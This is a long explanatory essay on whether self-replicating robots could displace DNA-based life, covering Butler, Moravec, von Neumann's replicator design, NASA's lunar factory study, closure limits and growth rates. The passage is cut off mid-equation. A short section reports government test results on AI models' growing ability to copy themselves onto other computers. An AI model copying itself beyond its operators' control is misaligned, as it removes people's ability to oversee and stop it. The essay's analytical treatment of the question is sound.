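# Could self-replicating robots displace DNA-based life, and would mind uploading make it more likely?

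## The argument and its terms

DNA-based life means all organisms that store their hereditary information in DNA, including bacteria, fungi, plants and animals, humans among them. Since the 1860s, novelists, engineers and scientists have asked whether machines could replace some or all of it. The machines in question build working copies of themselves. Their numbers can double repeatedly, and each copy needs energy, materials and land, which living things also need. Some writers conclude that such machines could marginalize or end DNA-based life. A further claim is that mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a human mind into a computer, would make displacement by machines more likely.

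Together the two claims make an argument with five premises:

1. Machines can copy themselves without human help.
2. They compete with living things for resources, and they can win.
3. Selection (the process by which variants that leave more copies come to make up more of a population) or economic pressure favours the machines that expand.
4. Nobody stops them.
5. Uploads make one or more of premises 1 to 4 more likely.

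Displacement needs premises 1 to 4 together. Machines that cannot copy themselves stay as few as their makers decide. Machines that copy themselves but lose the contest for sunlight or metal stay marginal, and a winning design that nothing pushes to spread may sit in one factory for good. If somebody halts the spread in time, the other three premises can all be true and do no harm. So the chance of displacement by this route is a product:

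P(displacement) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

A person who gives even odds at every step arrives at one in sixteen, about 6%.

Premise 5 is a different sort of claim because it compares a world with uploading to a world without it. It can be true even if displacement is improbable in both. If uploading raised the chance from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, it would double the risk, but the risk would still be small. Displacement could also be close to certain even if uploading made no difference to it.

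Premise 5 as it stands also does not establish that uploading makes displacement more likely, because uploading might strengthen one premise and weaken another. Suppose it raises the probability of premise 3 from 0.5 to 0.6, because uploads speed the growth of machine industry, and lowers that of premise 4 from 0.5 to 0.4, because uploads also make quick and capable guards. The product of the two probabilities then falls from 0.25 to 0.24. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why anyone who argues that uploading raises the risk has to account for its effects on all four premises.

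### Self-replicating machines

A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a group of machines, that builds working copies of itself from materials around it. The idea of counting groups goes back to the English author Samuel Butler. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) recounts how his novel *Erewhon* (1872) likened a complicated machine to a city or a society, and used the examples of bees pollinating plants and ant colonies in which only some ants reproduce. On this view, an industrial district can replicate even if no single machine in it can make a copy of itself.

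Reproduction always involves both a structure and its surroundings. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter from a history of self-replicators, traces this point through almost every technical writer on the subject. A machine can be simpler when its surroundings contribute more, but it can reproduce in a wider range of places when it does more for itself. Closure is the share of its own parts, energy and instructions that a system supplies without outside help. A robot that assembles other robots from delivered motors and chips has low closure, and people can stop it from reproducing by ending the deliveries. Premise 1 requires closure high enough that people cannot stop reproduction this way.

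The same chapter distinguishes three kinds of replicator that engineers have aimed to build. Standard-replicators make faithful copies of themselves. Evo-replicators vary and evolve. Maker-replicators manufacture other goods as well as copies of themselves, as in the mathematician John von Neumann's theoretical design, and many of their developers try to prevent evolution. The difference matters for premise 3. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) follows the nanotechnology writers Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler in defining a self-replicator as an engineered system that can make exact copies of itself where resources are limited. Selection cannot act on copies that are all identical. If every copy is perfect, the only remaining pressure is economic and comes from owners who profit from having more of the machines.

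As of 2018, according to Taylor and Dorin, nobody had built the large mechanical self-reproducers that early writers imagined. They pointed instead to computer viruses, nanomachines and manufactured bacteria. The bacteria carry DNA, so they are among the life that self-replicating robots could displace.

### Uploads

An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) describes the procedure as a scan of the brain's structure, from which engineers build a software model. The paper distinguishes emulation, which copies the low-level functions that produce behaviour, from simulation, which tries to match only the outward behaviour. Once running, the upload starts with the traits of the original person, and its own experiences then shape it.

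In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes two ways to upload a mind. Surgeons could gradually replace parts of a brain, or they could scan it and load the scan into a computer. The definition applies whether or not the upload is conscious or is the same person as the original, and the argument about displacement depends on what uploads do.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) noted in *After Life* that one could copy an upload into similar machines and get two or more thinking versions of the same person. But each copy needs a computer that somebody or something has to build, so an upload is not itself a self-replicating machine, though it might run one. An upload also has no DNA. If every human being uploaded and no biological humans remained, the people might persist in some sense, but their species would have died out. Brad Leithauser (1989) made this point in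 *No Loyalty to DNA*, his review of Moravec's book *Mind Children* for *The New Yorker*, where he observed that each individual would become deathless while humanity as a whole would vanish.

### Three grades of displacement

Displacement means that machines take resources until living things decline. It has three grades: loss of human control, human extinction, and the end of all DNA-based life. The end of all DNA-based life would include human extinction, which would end human control. But evidence for a milder grade is not evidence for a more severe one, and much of the confusion in the subject comes from treating it as if it were.

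*Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler's 1863 newspaper letter, describes humans losing control to machines without going extinct. The machines become supreme, and humans are to them what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler thinks people would probably be better off, because the machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and build new machines, and so would have the same interest in human welfare that a farmer has in his cattle's. If he was right about this dependence, it would keep humans alive as servants.

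A later version of the argument doesn't even involve a contest for resources. Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, reprints a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber, on how people might drift into dependence on machines. They let machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions work out better, until the system is too complex for people to run and switching it off would amount to suicide. Evidence for this drift would be about who manages the system and would have no bearing on who gets resources such as farmland. In Kaczynski's other scenario, a small elite keeps full control of the machines and, having no further use for everyone else, may exterminate them or bring down the birth rate. Most of humanity could then disappear while humans still controlled the machines.

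The best-known argument that robots could cause human extinction comes from Moravec's book *Robot*, which Joy quotes at length. Moravec argues that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until humans could no longer afford the necessities of life and died out. He compares this with the joining of North and South America, which were separated by a sunken isthmus ten million years ago. On his account, after the isthmus rose, northern placental mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Even if he is right about both the economics and the palaeontology, his argument can support a claim about one kind of animal replacing another without extending to the rest of the biosphere. High prices kill creatures that have to buy their food, which grasses and soil bacteria do not.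 The placentals also carried DNA, as the marsupials did, and South America stayed full of life.

Ending all DNA-based life would require a mechanism that reaches plants and microbes. Drexler described one in *Engines of Creation*. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than 1980s solar cells could crowd out real plants, and tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread on the wind and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. This scenario, commonly called grey goo, requires no intelligence, and Joy thought a laboratory accident could start it. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* estimates that carbon-rich replicators might convert about a quarter of Earth's biomass in as little as a few weeks. That would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but three quarters of the biomass would remain. Killing all remaining life would require either further conversion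 or a collapse of everything that depended on the lost biomass, and each of those needs its own evidence.

Outlasting DNA-based life is different from displacing it. *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024) raises the possibility that machines will go on evolving long after all of Earth's nucleic-acid life has ceased to exist. Taken alone, that is a claim about survival. Machines could outlive the biosphere because the sun grew too hot for it, without taking any of its land.

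### From Butler to Bernal

Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844) had already described with wonder the machines making machines in Manchester. Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines in a letter published under the name Cellarius in *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, less than four years after *The Origin of Species*. He proposed that usefulness to man plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants, so the watch might drive the clock to extinction, much as the great saurians had died out. Machines already helped to make other machines, he noted, but they would depend on humans to continue their kind until they developed reproductive organs of their own. Whether they would do so is premise 1, which Butler left as an open question. He still expected the machines to win, and called for the immediate destruction of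 every one of them. If that was impossible, he wrote, it proved that human servitude had begun.

In 1865 Butler instead treated machines as extensions of the human body that improve their users. He was suspicious of them again in *Erewhon*, where he argued that economic interest drives the process. People spend enormous labour on making machines "breed" better because they believe they will profit from it.

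The selection half of premise 3 came from Alfred Marshall, then at Cambridge, who later helped found neoclassical economics. Around 1867 he gave a talk about a learning machine with a brain of wheels and bands. Taylor and Dorin quote him as supposing that the machine might make others like itself, with slight accidental variations. Those best suited to their environment would supply themselves most easily with fuel and stay active longest, and natural selection would then be "in full operation". Few people could have known of the paper before it was published in 1994.

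Twentieth-century fiction explored the other premises. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots revolt but cannot make more of themselves without a secret formula that the humans hold, so the outcome of the struggle depends on who controls the instructions. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter on these stories, notes that the human birth rate in the play had collapsed for unexplained reasons, so the robots do not account for all of humanity's decline. In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929), machines design their own offspring and humans die out, which only a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery could have prevented. In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), the machines are friendly, and they survive after invaders from another solar system finish off the humans. Anatoly Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island* (1958) combines selection and resources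 in a small experiment. An inventor releases a self-copying metal crab on a desert island with a supply of metals, an arms race follows, and a large evolved crab kills him for the metal in his false teeth.

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal treated the matter as a forecast in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He proposed hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, each home to twenty or thirty thousand people. A globe would use sunlight and asteroid material, and would in time build another globe. As the globes multiplied, they would compete for both resources until the competition drove some colony out of the solar system. This matches premise 3, except that Bernal's replicators carry people, so DNA-based life spreads with them. Bernal foresaw a "mechanical man" who replaces his body part by part, the nearest thing in this early literature to uploading. He expected the makers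 of artificial life to keep it as a tool and let it evolve freely only in experiments, which amounts to denying premise 4. He also suggested that humanity might divide, with one branch following the machines and the other staying with nature.

### Genetic takeover and "out of a job"

The argument that DNA-based life could end draws on a scientific idea about how life began. The Glasgow chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that one genetic material could replace another in small steps, even if the two had nothing in common chemically. He called this genetic takeover. *The Origin of Life* explains that organisms with one genetic material synthesise other molecules under its control, and a second genetic material arises among those molecules. Without such a mechanism, whatever came before DNA would seem to have had to resemble it, since the line of descent would break if new machinery could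 not read the old genes.

Cairns-Smith thought that life had already replaced its hereditary system once. *Life's Crystal Code* describes his candidate for the first carrier of hereditary information, layered clay crystals, whose layers would have played the role of base pairs in DNA. Bernal had suggested in 1949 that clays helped to bring life's first molecules together. Cairns-Smith's theory would be a real precedent for the replacement of a whole hereditary system if it were established, but it is not. David Darling, in *Cairns-Smith, Alexander Graham (1931–2016)*, says that biochemists considered the theory seriously but that it never won wide acceptance. The physicist Paul Davies, in a comment that *A. G. Cairns-Smith* reproduces, found very little experimental support for the clay theory but judged the principle of takeover sound.

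If the principle is sound, it shows that a takeover is possible, but it does not establish how often one happens or what becomes of the old carriers. In Cairns-Smith's scheme, the new material arises inside a continuous line of organisms. Robots would instead be built in factories, separate from the organisms that made them, and would have to outcompete those organisms to replace them.

Moravec applied the idea of genetic takeover to machines in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that human culture already stores most of its knowledge outside the genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers, but still needs biological people to keep going. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without human help, that need would end and the new genetic takeover would be complete: "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He based his timetable on the retina, estimating that a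 computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do its work, and 10,000 times as many to do the work of the whole brain. In 1989 he expected supercomputers to reach that speed, ten trillion instructions per second, in a little over twenty years.

When Moravec wrote that DNA would be out of a job, he meant that it would be unnecessary, and many unnecessary things survive. He also wrote of a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change", which sounds like extinction. Leithauser, however, read the book as forecasting a new fork in the tree of life, with an empire of inorganic life beside the organic one. Neither reading implies that bacteria would die out.

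### An argument with several authors

No published text seems to state the five premises as one argument. The closest ones discuss both the robots and uploading but don't state the connection between them. In the first half of *After Life*, machines overtake biology, and in the second, people move their minds into machines. Moravec offers uploading as a remedy for the disappointment of being upstaged by our artificial progeny, since it lets people join in. He does not say that it makes the takeover more likely.

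Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, comes closer. He wrote that once an intelligent robot exists, a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself is only a small step away, and in the next paragraph he turns to people "downloading" themselves into their technology. He worries about what would be lost in the transfer, since the result would probably not be human in any sense we understand. But he also mentions in passing that Moravec's *Robot* dwells on how dangerous a human could become once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot. This may be the clearest hint of premise 5 in either author.

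Joy's essay came out in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. On 1 April, Joy, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil met at Stanford University for a public symposium organised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The computing pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. It includes the questions of whether the uploading of full minds will become commonplace and, soon after, whether our children or grandchildren will be the last generation to know the human condition. Again, there is no claim that one bears on the other.

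The most direct objection at the symposium came from Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, who disputed premise 2. In an answer now on his website, The Technium, titled *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that replacement is rare in nature. Most new species fit in among the old ones, because inventing a niche is much easier than taking an occupied one, and most extinctions have other causes, such as climate change or comets. Moravec also argued from natural history but drew the opposite conclusion. Who is right depends partly on whether machines and organisms would need the same things.

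The argument therefore combines premises from different writers. Moravec and Joy hold premise 1. Drexler argued premise 2 for plants and microbes, and Moravec argued it for humans. Marshall supplied the version of premise 3 based on selection, and Butler and Moravec supplied the version based on markets. Butler and Wright were fatalists about premise 4, while Moravec allowed that governments could tax the robots and keep humans in style, "perhaps for a long while". Premise 5 has the least support in this older literature. The economist Robin Hanson developed its mechanism most fully, working out how an economy of cheaply copied uploads might grow.

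## How a machine could build a copy of itself

Premise 1 requires a machine to build a working copy of itself without human help, and people have often argued that no machine could. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), from a 1980 summer study, lists the usual arguments. One is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. For example, an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars could build an assembly line. Another argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that self-copying leads to an infinite regress. To make a copy, the machine needs a description of itself. That description is one of its parts, so it has to contain a description of the description, which has to contain another, and so on forever.

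### Von Neumann's scheme

The way out of the regress came from von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a conference paper that appeared in 1951. His self-reproducing machine has four components:

- a constructor, A, which reads a description of a machine and builds that machine from parts in its surroundings;
- a copier, B, which duplicates any description it receives;
- a controller, C, which runs the other two in the right order;
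- a description, φ, on something like a tape.

The tape describes A, B and C together and leaves itself out. Reproduction then takes three steps.

1. The controller gives the tape to the constructor, which carries it out as instructions and builds a new A, B and C. The new machine has no tape yet.
2. The controller gives the same tape to the copier, which duplicates it mark by mark. What the marks mean makes no difference at this stage.
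3. The controller puts the new tape into the new machine, separates it from the parent and sets it going.

The offspring is A + B + C + φ(A + B + C), the same as the parent. The tape only has to describe A + B + C, a finite machine without a tape, and the offspring gets its tape from step 2, so there is no regress. Similarly, a manual for building a whole workshop, including its photocopier, doesn't need a chapter on how to write the manual, because the photocopier can make a copy for the next workshop.

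The constructor can build anything that its parts allow and its tape describes, including machines more complicated than itself, contrary to the claim that machines can only make simpler things. If the tape also describes another product F, so that it reads φ(A + B + C + F), each round of reproduction yields a copy of the machine plus one F. Such a machine is a maker-replicator. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of the history of self-replicators cited earlier, traces the first appearance of the idea to von Neumann's work.

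Cells use DNA in the same two ways. When a cell makes proteins, molecular machines called ribosomes carry out the instructions in its genes, working from RNA transcripts. When the cell prepares to divide, enzymes called polymerases duplicate the DNA letter by letter, whatever the letters code for. Mange and Sipper accordingly call von Neumann's constructor the artificial version of the ribosome. Von Neumann saw the parallel himself. In a passage read out in a recording on the oral-history site Web of Stories, he remarks that the tape does roughly the work of a gene and that the copier performs "the fundamental act of reproduction". As *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* notes, biologists already had evidence in 1944 that DNA carries heredity, but he proposed his scheme before Watson and Crick worked out its structure in 1953. (An error in the copied tape would pass to all later generations,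 which matters for premise 3.)

Von Neumann worked out two versions. In the first, the "kinematic" machine, a robot moves among spare parts. It picks up one part at a time, checks it against the tape, throws it back if it is wrong, and joins the right parts together until it has built a duplicate of itself. He described this version only informally. The second version exists on an endless checkerboard, an idea he took from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Each square can be in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. Most squares start in a passive state, and signals from active squares can turn them into working components. Von Neumann formally demonstrated that a pattern of squares in this version can compute anything computable, build any pattern of the permitted kind, and build itself.

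A machine could also copy itself without a stored description. Freitas and Zachary (1981) mention designs by Richard Laing in which a machine has two halves, each able to inspect and rebuild the other. So I think we can treat the logical part of premise 1 as settled.

Neither version covers the industrial half of the problem, which includes mining, smelting and making parts. The kinematic version starts with ready-made parts, and on the checkerboard a passive square becomes a working one as soon as the right signals arrive.

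### Closure

Von Neumann noted that one can easily avoid the problem by choosing convenient parts. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another robot to complete it. Such a robot "reproduces", but whoever supplied the nearly finished robot has done almost all the work. *More Recent Developments*, the next chapter of the same history, explains that the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the term *Rahmen*, or frame, for the surroundings in which a replicator can function. The frame includes any energy, information, tools and prefabricated parts that the surroundings supply, such as the nearly finished robot in NASA's example. Zuse began building an assembly machine as a first step towards his own replicator, but gave it up in 1974.

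Closure measures the same thing from the machine's side. NASA divides it into three:

- Matter: can the system obtain and shape all the materials and parts it consists of?
- Energy: can it generate enough power, in the right form, to build a copy?
- Information: can it control every step of the work?

A factory has closure of parts if it can make every part it contains, down to the last screw. For perfect closure, it must also make enough of each part, and fast enough. Such a factory would still take in sunlight and ore, so it wouldn't break the laws of thermodynamics.

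The list tends to grow as one works through it. A factory that cannot make its own bearings needs a bearing machine, which has parts of its own, and some of those may need further machines. Suppose that each part on the list adds, on average, r new parts. If the list starts with N parts, its final length is

N + rN + r²N + … = N / (1 − r), provided that r is less than 1.

If the list starts with 1,000 parts, it ends at 2,000 when r = 0.5 and at 10,000 when r = 0.9. When r is 1 or more, the list never ends, so no finite factory could make everything on it.

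There is good reason to think the list ends. Human industry as a whole already makes all the machines that make its machines, so at least one closed set exists. But that set is enormous, and people run it. The NASA team did not know the smallest set of machines that could do the same. A finite list can still include far more machines than a robot, or even a factory, could contain.

Materials raise a further difficulty, which Freitas and Zachary put into a formula. For each element n, they calculate how many kilograms of raw soil a factory must process to obtain the amount of n in one kilogram of factory:

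Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the finished factory, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the chemistry recovers, which they set at 0.93. Lunar soil is about 6.8% aluminium, so a factory that was one-tenth aluminium would need only 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory to supply it. Copper makes up only about 14 parts per million of the soil, so a factory that was 1% copper would need about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. A designer who wants closure would therefore use aluminium wiring instead of copper.

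If a processing plant extracts every element it needs from the same batch of soil, the element that is scarcest relative to need determines how much soil it must process. For a machine with the mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, complete materials closure, meaning that every element comes from the soil, took 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. For the lunar factory, which used only 18 elements, it took 45 kilograms. In both cases closure passed 90% at between 2 and 14 kilograms, so most of the digging is for the last few per cent of the materials. Importing those would be more economical.

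### NASA's lunar factory

These figures come from a design for a 100-tonne "seed" that lands on the Moon and unpacks itself. Five paving robots melt the lunar soil with focused sunlight to lay a floor. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the site and carry the soil to a chemical plant, which separates it into useful elements. A fabrication plant casts and cuts parts from metal and molten basalt, and assembly robots put them together. A roof of solar cells supplies power, nominally 1.7 megawatts. The whole seed forms a disc 120 metres across and takes a year to set up. After that it should produce 100 tonnes of its own components per working year, enough for one copy of itself.

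The team largely chose the 100-tonne mass and one-year replication time rather than calculating them. Its estimates for the subsystems added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, a range that includes 100. The team chose 100 because it was roughly what four Apollo missions could carry, it lay between the figures of earlier studies, and equipment such as the acid-leaching plant could not be made small enough for a much smaller version. It assumed the replication time on similar grounds. In a table in the study, each working year takes two calendar years, so the first ten generations of growth would take about twenty years rather than ten. The team called its numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle.

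Describing the lunar factory took an estimated 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. That was a great deal of storage in 1980, but it now fits on a cheap memory card, so the length of von Neumann's tape is not an obstacle to building the factory.

Accounts of this design often give its closure as 90–96%, but that figure comes from earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to replicate. For example, in a reference design on the National Space Society's website, about 4,400 of the roughly 100,000 tonnes that the factory would turn out each year were materials and components from Earth, either because the Moon lacked them or because they were too hard to make in space. The team designing the replicating factory aimed for 100% closure of materials, parts and energy, including computer chips, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. It did not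 insist on closure of information, since people on Earth could operate the factory by remote control.

The 100% figure looks weakest for chips. Freitas and Merkle give the mass of the chip plant as 7 tonnes, while the main table of the NASA study lists 3 tonnes for electronics. Either would be tiny by present standards. One of the newest lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print the patterns on the most advanced chips, weighs about 150 tonnes, 1.5 times as much as the entire lunar seed, and a chip factory needs many other machines. The lunar plant would presumably have made much cruder chips, which might be good enough to run a furnace. It is less clear that they could run a factory with nobody in it, because the more a factory has to do without people, the more computing it needs.

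### How imports limit growth

Suppose then that a factory of 100 tonnes reaches 96% closure by mass and imports the rest. Each copy needs 4 tonnes from outside. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, which means 1,023 copies and 4,092 tonnes of imports. The tenth doubling alone takes 2,048 tonnes, slightly more than the first nine together. For a factory of mass M with closure c, the imports over n doublings come to

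M × (1 − c) × (2ⁿ − 1).

The factories multiply exponentially only if the deliveries do too. Suppose one factory and all its descendants each copy themselves once a year, and suppliers can send at most 400 tonnes a year, enough for 100 copies. The population doubles for seven years, reaching 128, and then grows by 100 a year. It takes sixteen years to pass 1,024, which unlimited doubling would reach in ten. Unlimited doubling would produce about a million factories in twenty years, but at 100 a year that would take more than ten thousand years.

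Better closure delays the limit but doesn't remove it. At 99.9% closure, each copy needs only 100 kilograms of imports, so the same 400 tonnes would be enough for 4,000 copies a year. This fortyfold reduction in imports per copy would allow five more doublings, so doubling could continue for twelve years instead of seven.

Measuring closure by mass also makes a factory look more independent than it is, because some essential parts it must import weigh little. NASA calls these "vitamin parts" and gives microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. A robot that is 99.9% home-made by weight still won't work if the missing 0.1% is its processor. Because chips are light, a machine population could keep growing from a stockpile for a while, but each doubling would use more chips than all the previous doublings combined.

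There are two ways around the limit. First, suppliers might expand. If robot factories were profitable customers, the chip industry would grow to serve them. The machines could then multiply only as fast as that industry grew, which is a much weaker limit than a fixed quota of imports. People could still stop the process by ending deliveries, as long as they ran the industry.

The other way is to count the chip factories as part of the replicator, along with their suppliers and their suppliers' suppliers. This was Butler's view of machines as a society. It makes complete closure much easier to believe in, since industry as a whole already has it except for human labour. But the replicator would then be something like an industrial economy, which a laboratory accident couldn't release. It would come about, if at all, by people gradually handing their jobs over to machines, and how fast it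 could double would depend on economics as much as engineering. Uploads matter here largely because they might supply the labour that people now provide.

### What physical machines have done

In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated a robot that builds a copy of itself. It was a tower of four cubes, each ten centimetres on a side. A diagonal cut divided each cube into two halves that could swivel against each other, and electromagnets on the faces let the cubes grip and release their neighbours. The tower bent over, put down a cube to start the copy, and added more cubes from fixed feeding points. The copy helped to complete itself towards the end, because the parent could not reach over a tower of its own height. The process took about two and a half minutes.

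The experimenters supplied each cube with a motor, magnets and a processor, and electricity came from the table. The replication program was already in the cubes' memory, so the robot never had to copy its own description. It acted as the constructor in von Neumann's scheme, with a sea of parts that contained only one kind of part. *More Recent Developments* traces such machines back to the self-reproducing blocks that Lionel Penrose made in the 1950s, and concludes that they are too slow, and too dependent on specialised surroundings, to show any significant evolution in practice.

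*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), from Lipson's later group at Columbia University, describes robots that grow by absorbing parts they find or take from other robots. The robots are built from modules called Truss Links, which are bars 28 centimetres long that weigh 280 grams. Each bar can stretch by about half its length, and magnets at its ends attach to other bars at almost any angle. A single bar can only crawl back and forth in a line.

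In the main experiment, six separate bars joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star, which merged into a flat shape like a diamond with a tail. This crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it more than 66% faster on a gentle downhill slope. In other trials, a robot replaced a bar whose battery had run down, and one robot lifted a flat arrangement of bars so that it could close into a new tetrahedron. Once the researchers had settled on a setup for this assisted folding, it worked in three of ten attempts.

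Wyder and colleagues let the robots receive energy and robot parts from outside, but allowed physical assistance only from other robots of the same kind. The rule didn't cover control, and a person at a keyboard operated the bars in all the physical experiments, sometimes by starting prepared scripts. The operator needed dozens of attempts to learn how to fold the bars into a tetrahedron, while the researchers adjusted the carpeted track, its ledge and an obstacle that the robot leaned on. The researchers also simulated 2,000 runs in which the bars moved at random for twenty minutes. The diamond with a tail formed in 44% of the runs, helped by favourable starting positions, but the tetrahedron never formed.

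People supplied the bars, which cost more than $200 each in materials, and they also charged the batteries, provided the track and made the decisions. The Columbia work shows that robots can repair and enlarge themselves if they have a supply of compatible parts, which could be useful to a machine population that already had factories. It doesn't show how machines could build those factories, so it makes no progress towards closure. The researchers call applications of the idea "distant but inevitable", but their experiments support "distant" better than "inevitable".

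Robots have a longer record of helping to build other robots in ordinary manufacturing. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka in which industrial robots would make industrial robots. The plant was expected to produce robots and other equipment worth about $70 million in its first year, with 100 people supervising. Five years later, it was expected to produce $300 million worth with 200 staff, less than a tenth of the number an ordinary machine factory of that size needed. A Japanese government study in the 1970s had listed self-reproduction among the goals for an unmanned factory.

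Makers of humanoid robots have revived the plan. In March 2025 the American company Figure announced a factory called BotQ, with an initial capacity of up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and said that its own robots would work on the production line. An announcement is weak evidence of what the robots can do. The number of hours of human work that go into each robot would be better evidence. Even if that number fell to zero, only assembly would be automated, and the factory would still depend on other firms for chips, magnets, metals and electricity, and on the people who keep those firms running. FANUC's 1980 plan had the same limitation, which is why robots can build robots for decades without any machine population being able to grow by itself.

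### Copying software

Programs are far easier to copy than machines. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported that leading models' success rate on its tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests were simplified, and the institute thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed.

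Even a 100% success rate would not prove premise 1, because a program that copies itself onto another computer only duplicates a description, which is the job of von Neumann's copier. Chip factories, power companies and mines did the constructor's job of making the machine that the description runs on. In Zuse's terms, the frame of a self-copying program is the whole computer industry. The number of copies can double within minutes while there are idle computers, but after that it can grow only as fast as somebody builds more computers.

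*More Recent Developments* describes a small-scale case, the ecologist Tom Ray's Tierra system of the early 1990s, in which short programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory. They competed for memory and processor time, and some became very efficient at it, but none could add memory to the computer.

Software could still bring premise 1 closer to being true by providing closure of information, the one kind of closure that NASA's team was willing to leave to people on Earth. This would take a program able to run mines, chemical plants and assembly lines without supervision, which could then be copied to every factory at almost no cost. The factories would also need robots dexterous enough to carry out its instructions, and copying the program would not speed up the digging, smelting and construction that determine how long each new plant takes to build.

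## How machines and living things would compete for energy and land

Living things already use most of the land and sunlight that a growing population of machines would need. According to Premise 2, the machines could take both. People often imagine robots multiplying so fast that they overwhelm everything else. The usual measure of this speed is the doubling time, the time a population or stock of machines takes to double.

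### How fast each side can double

Bacteria double the fastest. *Chapter 4 Growth and Physiology*, from a set of course notes, gives a doubling time of about 20 minutes for the gut bacterium *E. coli*. BBC Science Focus' *Which living thing grows the fastest?* gives 10 minutes for some strains of another species in ideal conditions. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, takes a day or two. Giant kelp can grow 60 centimetres a day, but that is only 2% of the length of a 30-metre kelp. Growing 2% a day, it would take about five weeks to double.

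*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 analysis by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, estimates how fast fruit flies could multiply. In warm conditions a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, one pair could become 202 flies in eight days, so the population would double in little more than a day. Davidson and Hadshar chose flies because they have brains and can act on what they sense, as a useful robot must. The two guess that the best possible machines could double in days or weeks.

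With today's technology they expect something far slower, even if AI systems did all the thinking. One of their estimates starts from American factories, which in 2022 added value worth about half of their physical capital. If the factories had made only more factories, they would have doubled in roughly two years, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. Another estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back the cost of building it. The simplest calculation gives five months, and corrections in both directions bring it to about a year. Their overall conclusion is about a year in the main text but "a few years" in an appendix. Both estimates also use prices as a proxy for physical copying, and prices would change a great deal in an economy like this.

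In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy could grow with robots and computer chips in place of workers. He uses von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it put all its output back into itself, and applies it to the US government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from each other. He finds that output would double roughly every year. Doubling would take 20 months if half the output went to people, and closer to two years than one if the economy gave up fossil fuels. Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and the person who posted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.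 That seems fair, because Binder calculates how fast an economy without workers would grow but takes premise 1 for granted.

Current trends in robot production are a poor guide to how fast self-replicating robots could multiply. According to Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, the world's output of robots doubles about every three years, averaged over all types, while output of humanoids has been doubling every six months. But factories made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and people ran those factories. Epoch AI also expects a shortage of precision gearboxes to hold humanoid production to around 500,000 a year, about five doublings above the 2025 level, until suppliers expand.

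Microbes' faster doubling would not by itself decide a contest with machines, because doubling times describe growth when resources are plentiful and don't show who would survive a shortage. In the year that a robot economy might take to double once, *E. coli* has time to double 26,000 times, but it never does because it runs out of food. *It is hard for complex organisms to evolve* quotes a calculation by the biochemist Nick Lane that *E. coli* doubling unchecked would outweigh the Earth 2,664 times over within two days. In reality, Lane writes, bacteria are "normally half starved" and spend most of their lives waiting for a meal.

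### The energy limit

Energy sets a limit on how fast solar-powered machines can multiply, however good their robots are. Let E be the energy it takes to build one unit of machinery, including its solar panels, and P the power the unit then supplies, averaged over days, nights and seasons. If N units put all their power into building more units, the population grows at the rate

dN/dt = (P / E) × N,

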